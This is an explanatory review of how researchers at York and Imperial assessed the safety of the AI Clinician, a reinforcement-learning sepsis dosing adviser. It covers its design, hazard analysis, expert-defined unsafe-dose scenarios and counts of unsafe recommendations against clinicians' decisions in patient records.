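# Safety assurance of the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment adviser, before clinical use

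## The AI Clinician and what safety assurance asks of it

The AI Clinician is a computer program that recommends drug doses for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Researchers at Imperial College London and in the United States built it from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and published it in 2018. For each four-hour period of a patient's stay, it recommends a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Between 2020 and 2022, safety engineers at the University of York, working with the Imperial team for part of that time, studied how this program and a closely related one could harm patients. They also asked what evidence a hospital or regulator would need before a doctor used such advice at the bedside.

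### Two drugs and no agreed dose

Sepsis is organ failure that sets in when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, cite an estimate that it causes one in five deaths worldwide. Antibiotics attack the infection, but supporting the circulation is harder. Sepsis widens the blood vessels, so blood pressure falls and the organs get too little blood. Fluid adds volume to the circulation, and vasopressors tighten the vessels. Clinicians often gauge the effect by mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. The recommended target in 2019 was 65 mm Hg.

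Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, describe how too much or too little vasopressor or fluid can harm a patient. If a patient with low blood pressure gets no vasopressor and little or no fluid, the pressure stays low until organs fail, and the patient may die. Too much vasopressor pushes the pressure so high that it raises the risk of bleeding, stroke and organ failure. A patient who is short of circulating volume needs fluid, but surplus fluid accumulates in the body, which is a known risk factor for organ failure. Doctors commonly give large volumes of fluid to a patient who passes little urine, although the extra fluid may do harm and fail to improve the blood supply to the kidneys.

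Between the extremes, nobody knows the right dose. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) listed the questions that decades of research had left open: how much fluid a given patient needs, which patients need vasopressors and when to start them, how to balance the two, and which measurements to target. Randomised trials of different blood-pressure targets had found no difference in deaths. There was also good evidence that a treatment can improve a short-term measurement, such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen level, and still reduce longer-term survival. Doctors therefore vary a great deal in what they give. The developers saw this variation as an opportunity, because records of many different doses might show which ones worked.

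### How the program learned

The AI Clinician was built with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A chess program can learn this way by losing many games, but in intensive care the errors would kill patients, and Festor and colleagues knew of no simulator good enough to replace real patients. The Imperial team therefore trained the AI Clinician entirely on records of what doctors had done and which patients had survived. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, pointed out that relying on past records limits what a program can explore, which makes a truly optimal policy hard to learn.

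*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. The developers built the model on four-fifths of these and used the rest to choose among 500 candidate versions. For the final test, they used 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units, taken from a Philips database. They left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because the program would otherwise have learned from the choices of doctors who were no longer trying to keep the patient alive.

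Suppose a woman of 68 arrives with pneumonia and a MAP of 58. (She is invented; the settings below are the published ones.)

Her *state* is a summary of her condition. The program takes 48 variables from the last four hours, including her age, existing illnesses, heart rate, blood tests and urine output, and matches them to the nearest of 750 groups, which the developers made beforehand by clustering similar four-hour records. If she is placed in group 312, the program treats her exactly like every other patient in that group, even if she differs from them in other ways.

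The *action* is the pair of doses for the four hours. Each drug has five dose levels, which makes 25 possible pairs. The lowest level is zero, and the other four each hold a quarter of the non-zero doses in the records. The top levels cover any dose above 530 mL of fluid in four hours, or above 0.45 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram of body weight per minute. (The vasopressor figure is in norepinephrine equivalent, a common scale for different vasopressors.) The program recommends the median dose of the chosen level.

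Four hours later she has new measurements and perhaps a new state, and the program chooses again. The *reward* comes only at the end of her path, when she is discharged or dies. It is plus 100 if she is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and minus 100 if she is not. Four hours at a MAP of 40 therefore carry no penalty of their own, and matter only to the extent that patients in such states went on to die more often.

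A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. What doctors did in the records amounts to one policy, the "clinician policy", and the program's recommendations make up another. To choose between actions the program needs a *Q-value* for each one: the total reward to expect if the patient gets this action now and the policy's actions from then on. Under the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy the equation

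Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

where s is the present state, a the action, r the immediate reward and s′ the next state. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in that next state, and the average over the states that might follow. The discount γ, here 0.99, makes a later reward worth slightly less than an early one.

If the woman's stay runs for 14 more steps, about the average in the data, a reward at the end counts for 100 × 0.99¹⁴, or roughly 87. If 80 in 100 patients in her state survive after one pair of doses and 85 in 100 after another, the two Q-values are about 52 and 61, and the program recommends the second pair.

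The developers estimated the chances of moving from state to state by counting the moves in the records. They then applied policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, works out its values, switches every state to its best action, and repeats until nothing changes. The estimates are based on fairly little data. Some 13,700 training admissions of about 14 steps each contain fewer than 200,000 decisions, spread over 18,750 combinations of state and action. That is about ten decisions per combination on average, and far fewer for doses that doctors seldom gave.

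### What the 2018 policy recommended

On average, the resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Vasopressors can cause strokes, and the increase in their use would have been large. Patients in the Philips records were on them 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy's recommendations.

Komorowski and colleagues based their claim of benefit on two findings. They estimated the policy's value from the recorded treatment of other patients, and the median estimate was 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 56.9 for the doctors. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had matched the recommended ones. The second finding is weak evidence of benefit, because doctors may have agreed with the program about straightforward patients and departed from it in difficult cases. The matched patients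 would then have done better even if the advice were worthless. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called for clinical trials. In their 2019 reply to a critique by Jeter and colleagues, they wrote that the program was "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

The developers took one precaution by dropping every transition that occurred fewer than five times in the records, so that the program could choose only among doses that doctors had given with some regularity. In support, Komorowski and colleagues reported in their 2019 reply that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states.

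I doubt that this protects patients very much.

With 25 actions available, doctors who spread their choices evenly would take each one 4% of the time, so 5% is a low threshold, and in the other 237 states the recommended action did not meet it. Doctors' common choices can also be wrong, and a dose that suits most patients in group 312 may be dangerous for one of them. The four-hour step is a further problem because a patient in shock can deteriorate much faster than that. The authors conceded that the interval was coarse and called it an initial trade-off between the data available and the ability to model acute changes.

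### The York model

The York engineers, Jia and colleagues, adapted a different program, the model that Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues published in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). Komorowski and Celi worked on both this model and the AI Clinician, and both use the Boston records, four-hour steps and 25 actions. But this model uses a neural network to calculate a Q-value for each action directly from the patient's measurements, without grouping patients. Two patients whom the AI Clinician would put in the same group can therefore get different advice.

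The rewards differ as well. The model of Raghu and colleagues earns plus 15 if the patient survives the intensive-care stay and minus 15 if not, and it also collects small rewards and penalties at every step. These depend on the SOFA score, which rises as organs fail, and on lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen:

r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero, otherwise 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

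The function tanh flattens out at plus or minus 1, so lactate can't add or subtract more than 2 points in one step. Lactate still outweighs SOFA within that limit, since a one-unit rise in lactate subtracts about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA.

An earlier version by the same group, also from 2017, rewarded only survival, and the group noted that training is slow when the only signal comes at the end. Intermediate rewards ease that problem, but they bring back the short-term measures that the AI Clinician's developers deliberately left out of their reward, reasoning that better numbers do not always mean more survivors. Raghu and colleagues also warned that they had few data on the sickest patients, those with SOFA scores above 15, that the model performed worse for them, and that relying on it in these cases might not be advisable.

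So the two safety studies examined different programs. A fault in the York model is a good reason to look for the same fault in the AI Clinician, but it does not show that the AI Clinician has it.

### Safety without an answer key

The AI Clinician's dose recommendations are hard to mark right or wrong, because a sepsis record contains only one sequence of doses and one outcome. It doesn't show what another dose would have done, and experts disagree on what the right dose was. A program that reads mammograms is easier to test, because the tester can find out whether the woman had cancer.

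They do agree that some answers are wrong. In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a post about the project, Festor and Komorowski gave the example of giving more fluid to a patient who is already overloaded with it. They compared such errors to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. Engineers can specify and test that a car avoids walls without first defining perfect driving, though avoiding walls does not make the car safe in every situation.

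*Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) defines a hazard as a situation that could lead to harm if nobody controls it, such as delivering a drug at the wrong rate. Safety engineers find hazards by asking "what if" questions, then identify possible causes, such as a nurse mistyping the rate on the pump, and effects, such as an abnormal heart rhythm. From each credible hazard they derive safety requirements, which make the error less likely or limit the damage. A safety case is a structured argument, based on the tests and analyses, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

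Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, interviewed two makers of medical machine-learning products and found that both largely inferred safety from performance measures such as the number of missed cases. Two firms are a tiny sample. Their approach is understandable when a program's only output is yes or no, but it works less well for doses. A program that saved five patients in a hundred and killed one with a massive overdose would still raise average survival, and the overdose would not be visible in the average.

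### AMLAS and the joint project

The Imperial and York researchers applied AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to the AI Clinician. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme developed the method. Before it begins, developers must establish safety requirements for the whole system, which here means the doctors, nurses and equipment as well as the software. Six stages follow, each contributing part of the safety case. The last column below matches the work that Festor and colleagues reported in 2022 to these stages.

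| AMLAS stage | What the developers do | The AI Clinician in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Work out how the learned component could contribute to hazards in the wider system | Clinical experts identified dangerous kinds of under- and overdosing |
| 2. Requirements | Turn those concerns into requirements for the component | The team defined combinations of patient condition and dose to avoid |
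| 3. Data management | Check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Outside the project; the team referred readers to the 2018 paper |
| 4. Model learning | Train a model that meets the requirements | The team retrained the program with penalties |
| 5. Verification | Check every requirement at least once | The team counted unsafe recommendations in the Boston records |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component in its setting of use | No field testing |

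The University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation funded the project through the same York programme. At York, Yan Jia, then a doctoral student, worked with the computer scientists Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid and John Burden and with Tom Lawton of Bradford Royal Infirmary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), a conference paper, and a longer journal article of 2021 together make up the York study, which concerns sudden changes of vasopressor dose. Jia and Habli then joined Paul Festor, Matthieu Komorowski, Anthony Gordon and Aldo Faisal of Imperial for the 2022 paper, the Imperial study. Jia identified the AI Clinician's lack of fixed rules against obviously dangerous decisions as a potential hazard.

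The University of York's project page, *Safety of the AI clinician*, lists three objectives: to review what British and American regulators require, to define how the program should behave, and to test it in safe settings before clinical use. For the third, the team went on to test the program with 40 doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit, which partly makes up for the missing deployment stage.

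The gap at stage 3 is harder to fix afterwards. Festor and colleagues acknowledged that their records probably still included some dying patients whose doctors had chosen not to treat low blood pressure, and others with a medical reason for unusual doses, such as a bleed around the brain that requires high blood pressure. Including these patients inflates the count of unsafe decisions by doctors, with whom the study compares the program, and distorts what the program learns.

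## What experts judged could go wrong

Both teams asked experts what could go wrong before counting anything in the patient records. The York engineers followed a set procedure, which they published in 2021, that starts from a diagram of how doctors and nurses would use the model. A year later the Imperial team published a shorter list of doses that intensive-care doctors said nobody should give. Each team identified some dangers that the other missed.

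### The doctor answers first

Jia and colleagues began with the workflow, because the model's doses can cause harm only if someone acts on them. In their design, the hospital first screens patients and suspects sepsis in anyone who has an early warning score above 3 and at least one "red flag", such as a newly altered mental state. If the patient needs fluid or vasopressor, the doctor proposes doses according to current practice before seeing the model's doses. The doctor then makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drugs. The same sequence covers the emergency treatment of the first hour and the steadier care afterwards, when patients often stay on these drugs for days.

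Most advisory programs show their advice first and let the doctor accept or change it. Jia and colleagues reversed this order, with the doctor choosing a treatment before seeing the advice, so that a later trial could measure how much the advice changed the doctor's choice. They were particularly concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. They thought that once a trial had built up confidence in the model, hospitals could show its advice first, as most programs do.

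If doctors no longer wrote down their own dose before seeing the model's, they would have less to compare it with, which could make the system somewhat less safe. A doctor who has just written down 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute will probably notice if the model proposes 0.8. The hazard analysis covers only the version in which the doctor decides first, so a hospital that changed the order would have to redo the part that deals with her decision.

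Nurses adjust the pump at the bedside, within general instructions from the doctor, so the patient may receive a different dose from the one the doctor chose.

### Five guidewords, six hazards

The team searched this workflow for hazards using SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a method descended from the chemical industry's HAZOP studies, in which engineers follow each flow of chemicals through a plant and ask what would happen if it departed from the plan. SHARD asks the same about flows of information. Analysts apply five guidewords to each flow: omission (nothing arrives), commission (something unintended arrives), early, late and incorrect. Using a fixed list helps analysts avoid considering only the failures they already have in mind.

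Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive-care consultant applied the guidewords to the delivery of vasopressor. They arrived at six hazards:

- The patient gets no vasopressor (omission).
- The patient gets vasopressor without needing it (commission).
- The patient gets the wrong vasopressor (incorrect).
- The patient gets a wrong single dose (incorrect).
- The dose changes suddenly between two consecutive doses (incorrect).
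- The patient gets vasopressor too late (late).

The authors wrote that the same steps would work for fluids, but the article covers only vasopressor.

The team left out the guideword "early", so the list has no hazard for giving vasopressor too soon. Researchers were still investigating whether septic patients benefit from starting it sooner, and the team couldn't call a dose premature without knowing the right time. This matters because the AI Clinician recommends vasopressor much more often than doctors do. If some of those extra doses came too soon, the closest hazard on the list would be "vasopressor without needing it", which is a different mistake.

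The hazard team was small, with five people and only one clinician, so nobody could check whether a second intensive-care doctor would have drawn up the same list. No nurse took part, although nurses prepare and adjust the doses. Jia and colleagues wrote that safe development needs at least clinicians, machine-learning experts, safety engineers and human-factors specialists (people who study how staff work with equipment), but their hazard team had no human-factors specialist.

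### Working back from the pump

The article traces one hazard, a sudden change of dose, to its causes. Clinicians normally change vasopressor doses gradually because these drugs act fast. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes. If the half-life is two minutes, about 97% of the drug is gone ten minutes after the pump stops.

The team expected a sharp drop in dose to cause acute low blood pressure, and possibly a stroke, kidney failure or a heart attack. A sharp rise could cause high blood pressure, a disturbed heart rhythm, a stroke, raised pressure inside the skull or fluid in the lungs. The team rated the severity "major/considerable" on a scale based on an NHS safety standard. The published table has no column for likelihood, so it doesn't show which causes deserve attention first.

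In SHARD, the analysts start from the last activity, the nurse giving the drug, and work backwards. An error there can arise within the activity itself or come from a wrong instruction passed on by the activity before it. The analysts then examine the doctor's final decision in the same way, and continue back to the data that enter the model. An error can change type as it passes from one activity to the next. For instance, if a new blood result fails to arrive (omission), the model may use an old value and recommend a wrong dose (incorrect).

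For the sudden change of dose, the team listed 19 causes.

Experts judged that giving the drug could go wrong in six ways (causes 1 to 6). The delivery line could kink. The pump could fail, perhaps because of an electrical fault or a badly fitted syringe. The line could come away from the patient, who may have pulled it out. Someone changing the syringe could forget to add the drug, so the pump delivers plain saline. The nurse could miscalculate while preparing the dose, or adjust it badly afterwards.

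Causes 7 to 9 concern **the doctor's decision**. She may not check the current dose. She may carry through a sharp change from her own first proposal, a cause outside the article's scope. Or she may accept a sharp change that the model recommends, for example out of automation bias.

Problems 10 to 14 concern the model. It could use too few patient features or the wrong ones. The reward could be too coarse, and the cost function, the quantity that training tries to minimize, could be unsuitable. The engineers could choose poor hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training. The training data could also be unsuitable.

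Experts identified five ways the **input data** could be wrong (15 to 19). Software could overwrite a patient's values with invalid ones. Staff could enter the wrong patient's data, or enter wrong values for the right patient, perhaps in the wrong units. Test results could be incorrect or arrive for the wrong patient.

The first eight causes could occur on a ward with no model, so a team that tested only the software would never find them. Examining the whole workflow reveals them, along with cause 9, which requires both a bad recommendation and a doctor who accepts it.

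The five model causes are much vaguer than the rest. A kinked line is a specific fault that a nurse can look for. "Training data not appropriate" would fit almost any model and almost any hazard, and does not explain why this model would swing between extreme doses. One likely reason is that the model recommends whichever dose has the highest Q-value, however narrow the margin. Suppose, with invented figures, that giving no vasopressor scores 9.10 and giving the maximum dose scores 9.08. Four hours later, a slightly different blood test result changes the scores to 9.05 and 9.07, and the recommendation goes from no vasopressor to the maximum dose. The original model's reward did not penalise the jump itself. An engineer could get from the list to this fault through the features or the cost function, but she would have to work out the mechanism herself.

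### From causes to requirements

The engineers next identified the point where the model's output reaches a person, which is when the doctor reads the recommendation. The failure to prevent there is "the model recommends a sharp change in dose". They made preventing it the top requirement, R0, and turned the five model causes into five supporting requirements. The last column of the table lists what they first claimed would meet each one.

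| Requirement | Cause it answers | How the team first met it |
|---|---|---|
| R0: Sudden changes in the recommended dose are close to clinician practice | The sharp recommendation itself | To be tested after training |
| R1: The patient features are sufficient to control sudden changes | 10, features | 47 features, including past doses |
| R2: The reward lets the model recognise the desired outcome | 11, reward | 90-day survival, SOFA score and lactate |
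| R3: The cost function penalises hazardous behaviour | 12, cost function | A standard cost function with one added term |
| R4: The engineers optimise the hyperparameters on validation data | 13, hyperparameters | Tuning by hand on a separate tenth of the patients |
| R5: Recognised criteria define the patient group | 14, training data | The Sepsis-3 definition: suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2 |

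Causes 15 to 19, the bad input data, they left to the designers of the user interface.

Jia and colleagues reasoned that a model that met the five supporting requirements, R1 to R5, should also meet R0, but that they had to test it to be sure. By their account, the first model met all five but still recommended sudden changes for far more patients than doctors did, so they changed the features and the cost function.

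Checking the supporting requirements could not have revealed this, because nobody can check words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate" without first looking at R0. The clearest example is R3, which requires a cost function that penalises hazardous behaviour. The team counted the first version as meeting R3, but the one term added to the standard function only discourages very large Q-values, whatever the dose, and is unrelated to sudden changes or any other hazard on the list. A reviewer who asked which hazardous behaviour the function penalised would have found the gap before training.

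R0 has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't define "close to clinician practice" numerically. The researchers later accepted a retrained model as meeting the requirement, although it made large jumps in 8% of test patients, against 3% for doctors. The model would have failed if they had set even a loose limit beforehand, such as twice the doctors' rate.

R0 also concerns only how often the changes occur, so a model that made as many of them as doctors do, but in the wrong patients, would pass.

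Exact requirements are hard to write in medicine. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* explains that traditional design methods need a precise description of the setting in which a system will work, whereas clinical systems involve many people and technologies that respond to one another as the situation changes. That is a good reason not to specify the right dose, but a team can still choose a tolerance and defend it.

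The York team counted a dose change as hazardous if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between two consecutive decisions. They chose this limit partly because the top dose level has a median of 0.786, so a move between zero and the top level exceeds the limit. They also cited clinical literature in which doses above 0.5 count as high and doses above 1.0 are rare.

The limit follows the model's dose levels very closely. The lowest non-zero level has a median of 0.04, and moving from there to the top level is a change of 0.746, just under the limit. A sudden move from a trace of vasopressor to the maximum therefore doesn't count, although it would affect the patient in almost the same way as a change that does. Consecutive decisions are also four hours apart, so the model's output doesn't show whether a nurse makes a large increase at once or spreads it over an hour. The drug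 acts so fast that this makes a big difference to the patient.

### Barriers in a bow-tie

The team recorded causes and safeguards in bow-tie diagrams. Each diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The safeguards appear as barriers on the lines between them, and each barrier groups several specific controls.

Jia and colleagues drew two linked diagrams with AdvoCATE, a software tool from NASA. In the first, the unwanted event is the model recommending a sharp change, and the causes are the five model faults. In the second, the unwanted event is a sudden change that reaches the patient, and the model's recommendation is one of the causes, along with the kinked line and the failed pump. Readers can use the two diagrams to trace how a badly chosen cost function could lead to a collapse in a patient's blood pressure.

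The two diagrams show six barriers: clinicians and their training, the infusion pump, the design of the model, the preparation of the data, evaluation, and interpretability, meaning information that helps a doctor judge a recommendation. The infusion pump is the barrier against a kinked line, and its alarm is the control. Another control is the nurse who goes back to the doctor with a concern. Hospitals had both controls long before anyone proposed a model. The unsuitable cost function has three controls, two under "design considerations" and one under "evaluation". One is the penalty on large jumps, which the team added to the diagram after the first model failed its test.

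The diagrams are useful for checking whether any of the 19 causes lacks a barrier. They are much less useful for judging how strong each barrier is, because a barrier looks the same however many failures it stops.

Interpretability looks like one of the weak points. To explain the recommendations, the team trained a simpler model to imitate them and ranked the patient features by their influence. The SOFA score came first, and blood pressure and white blood cell count also ranked high, which is medically sensible. But the simpler model predicted only whether a patient would get any vasopressor, not how much, so its output would be the same if the recommended dose jumped from 0.04 to 0.786. The ranking also describes the patients as a group rather than the individual being treated. It may help persuade a doctor that the AI Clinician is broadly reasonable, but it would not help her spot the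 hazard shown in the diagram.

The six barriers do not fail independently. The team designed, trained and evaluated the model on records from the same Boston hospital. If those records are misleading, for example because they leave out the reasons for unusual doses, three of the barriers weaken together.

### Four doses nobody should give

In the Imperial study, Festor and colleagues wanted safety constraints that would limit what the program could recommend, but found them hard to define for a disease with no expert consensus or good simulator. They borrowed a scheme used to monitor the safety of autonomous machines, which classifies a system's condition as safe, warning or catastrophic. A constraint either blocks an action that would take the system out of a safe condition or triggers a correction that brings it back. For example, a patient with very low blood pressure is already in a warning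 condition, and without treatment she can move closer to a catastrophic one.

The program advises on two drugs, and a doctor can give too little or too much of each. Expert clinicians defined extreme cases of these four errors and refined them over several rounds, drawing on the medical literature and limiting the cases to what the records could show. Festor and colleagues published them as four scenarios. Two use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how full the circulation is. All pressures in the table are in mm Hg.

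| Scenario | Patient | Dose | Why it is dangerous | Caveats from the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluid of 20 mL an hour or less | Lasting low pressure leads to organ failure and death | No clear threshold for low blood pressure |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | Excessive pressure raises the risk of organ failure, bleeding and stroke | No clear threshold for high pressure; some patients need it high, for example after a brain injury |
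| C | MAP of 55 or less and CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | The patient probably lacks circulating volume and goes untreated | CVP is a poor measure of volume, but the closest in the data |
| D | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, and over 10 litres more fluid in than out | Fluid above 240 mL an hour | The patient is unlikely to lack volume, and surplus fluid harms the organs | No clear CVP threshold for too much or too little volume |

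The University of York's project page mentions five scenarios but doesn't list them, and the article defines four. Since the experts revised the list several times, they may have dropped or merged one, but neither text explains the difference.

These are deliberately extreme cases. The invented 68-year-old woman's MAP of 58 is below the recommended target of 65, yet the program could advise no vasopressor and no fluid for her without triggering scenario A. The experts had some reason to leave this gap. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) explains that a single target for every septic patient is looking less and less appropriate. There is far less room for argument at a MAP of 55. Because any exact blood-pressure threshold is debatable, the Imperial team repeated its counts over a range of them.

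The dose limits also leave gaps. A patient with a MAP of 40 who gets the smallest dose of vasopressor does not fall under A, even though that dose may barely help her. The limits in B and D both lie within the AI Clinician's highest dose levels, so the program can trigger B or D only by choosing the top level, and a high dose below that level passes for any patient.

Festor and colleagues describe C as a subset of A. This is roughly true of the patients but not of the decisions. A patient with a MAP of 50 and a CVP of 3 who gets vasopressor and no fluid meets C but not A. C therefore separately tests whether the program recommends constricting blood vessels that contain too little fluid.

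### Who chose the rules

In their post for the University of York, Festor and Komorowski called the chosen cases "unquestionably dangerous". The records give some reason to question that, because more than half the time when scenario A was possible, doctors had made the decision that it labels unsafe. Many of them may have made a bad mistake, or many may have had a reason that the records don't contain, such as a dying patient or a brief dip in pressure that they expected to pass. The label "unsafe" describes a combination of numbers, and a doctor at the bedside might not always agree with it.

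The article credits the clinical expertise to two people, Anthony Gordon and Matthieu Komorowski, who had both helped build the AI Clinician. They knew how it tended to behave when they chose the tests, so they could have picked tests it would pass.

The list doesn't look tilted in the AI Clinician's favour. The system gives more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors do, so it should do well on A, where the error is to give almost nothing, and on D, where the error is to give too much fluid. It will probably do less well on B and C, which go against its usual recommendations. That is a reasonable mix, and the authors had little freedom to choose otherwise once they decided to cover both too much and too little of each drug. Outside doctors would still have made the list more convincing.

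*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) reports a later Imperial experiment that gives some idea of how far doctors agree on such labels. Three doctors on the research team designed six simulated sepsis patients with safe or unsafe advice and tested them on colleagues from Imperial's critical-care research group, who agreed with the safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time. This is encouraging, though the colleagues worked at the same institution and judged full patient histories, which contain much more information than a blood pressure and a dose. The 2022 article gives no agreement figure for scenarios A to D.

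### Dangers that the lists leave out

The York limit on dose jumps ignores the patient's blood pressure, even though going from zero to the maximum may be right for someone whose pressure has just collapsed. The Imperial scenarios include blood pressure but ignore the previous dose. The AI Clinician could move a patient with a MAP of 80 from no vasopressor to the maximum and back again every four hours without triggering any of the four scenarios. A program that passed either team's test could therefore still fail the other's. Combining the tests would have taken little extra work, since both teams used the Boston records.

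Festor and colleagues name further hazards that they did not turn into rules. Giving fluid rapidly can harm a patient with congestive heart failure, fluid in the lungs or kidneys, or acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. Scenario D would miss most of these patients because it applies only when a patient has taken in over 10 litres more fluid than she has lost and has both a high CVP and an adequate blood pressure. Even a small fraction of that surplus may be too much for a failing heart.

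The authors concede that the four scenarios "may appear arbitrary". They respond that the method is iterative, so a team can add scenarios in later rounds and adjust the penalty for each. They also describe the approach as necessary but not sufficient.

This is a fair defence of a first attempt but a much weaker assurance to a hospital, because the paper gives no rule for when to stop adding scenarios. SHARD is better here because a round ends once the analysts have tried every guideword on every activity. Even so, the York team skipped a guideword when it ran out of clinical evidence.

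Some of the missing rules would also be harder to add than the first four. Scenarios A to D need only pressures, doses and a running total of fluid, which the records hold as numbers. Heart failure may be recorded as an existing illness. A rule about fluid in the lungs would be harder to write, because doctors usually find the fluid by listening to the chest or looking at an X-ray. The York model uses personal details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and past doses, none of which directly records fluid in the lungs. A team would need another source for that information before it could write the rule.

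## Unsafe doses counted in patient records

Both teams applied their definitions to the Boston records. The York engineers counted patients with at least one dose jump, and the Imperial team counted decisions that matched any of its four scenarios. For comparison, each team made the same count for doctors. The York model did far worse than the doctors on dose jumps, while the AI Clinician did slightly better than the doctors on the four scenarios.

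### Dose jumps in 2,160 patients

Jia and colleagues tested the York model on 2,160 patients held out of its training. For each patient, they found the largest change in vasopressor dose between consecutive four-hour steps. Clinicians had changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 60 patients (3%). The unmodified model recommended a change that large for 756 (35%).

Jia and colleagues' 2020 conference paper reported 57 patients for the clinicians instead of 60, a difference too small to matter, and the same 756 for the model. It counted only dose changes of 0.786, from zero to the median of the top dose level or back, so the slightly wider 2021 definition may have added the other three patients.

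The model also recommended vasopressor 38% of the time, compared with 15% for clinicians. More frequent use must explain some of the jumps, because a patient who never gets the drug can't have a jump, but it probably doesn't explain most of them. If jumps had risen only in proportion to use, about 150 patients would have had one, not 756.

A patient with one jump in the recommended dose counts the same as a patient whose recommended dose swings up and down all day, so the count may understate how erratic the advice was. It may also overstate the danger, because the patients in the records received the doctors' doses and the model's earlier advice had no effect on them. Suppose the model recommends the maximum dose at noon, the doctor gives none, and the patient improves anyway. If the model then recommends zero at four o'clock, that counts as a jump. But if the patient had received the recommended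 dose at noon, her readings at four would have been different, and the model's advice might have been too.

The 35% therefore measures how much the advice swings when doctors keep treating patients their own way. This is still useful to know, because doctors are free to ignore the program.

### Why the York model jumps

Reinforcement learning normally treats the patient as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model therefore works out each dose from the current readings alone. Nothing requires the dose at four o'clock to be close to the dose at noon, so when two very different doses have nearly equal Q-values, a small change in the readings can make the recommendation jump from one to the other.

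The model had some information about earlier treatment, since its 47 patient features included the drugs already given. In principle it could have learned that moving straight from zero to the maximum dose is dangerous, but doctors rarely make such changes, so the records contain few examples of the consequences. Blood pressure can also collapse and recover within one four-hour step, which may barely change the SOFA score, lactate and survival on which the reward depended.

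Doctors use much more of the patient's history. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that neither a clinician nor a program could be expected to dose vasopressors well without knowing what had happened over the past 24 hours. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote the paper.

Sorting patients into groups is a further source of instability in the AI Clinician. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested how much the sorting matters. They divided records of septic patients from the Boston database into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With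 200 groups, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. If the advice depends this much on where the borders between groups fall, a patient near a border could get a very different dose after a trivial change in her condition.

Neither the York study nor the Imperial study reports how often the AI Clinician itself makes dose jumps.

### Four scenarios in 984,269 decision points

Festor and colleagues searched 984,269 decision points for their four scenarios. The table shows how often each patient condition arose and how often clinicians then gave the dose defined as unsafe in that scenario. The percentages are the published ones, a few of which were rounded down.

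| Scenario | Points with the condition | Share of all points | Unsafe decisions by clinicians | Share of points with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low pressure, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 2.9% | 15,630 | 53.7% |
| B: high pressure, maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 12.1% | 2,986 | 2.5% |
| C: low pressure and low CVP, no fluid | 661 | 0.06% | 356 | 53.8% |
| D: adequate pressure, surplus fluid and high CVP, maximum fluid | 9,409 | 1% | 3,517 | 37.4% |

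Overall, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2% of all points) and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079 (2.0%), or 6.6% fewer. In separate comparisons over a range of blood-pressure thresholds, the AI Clinician did better than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. The difference in scenario C, the rarest, was not statistically significant.

The result for B is surprising because the AI Clinician gives vasopressors more often than doctors do. The extra doses must either go mostly to patients whose blood pressure is not high or be below the top dose level.

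Scenario A accounts for about 70% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions, so the total mostly measures how often low blood pressure went untreated. Such a total favours a program that gives vasopressor freely. At about 84% of decision points, none of the four conditions was present, so no dose could have counted as unsafe.

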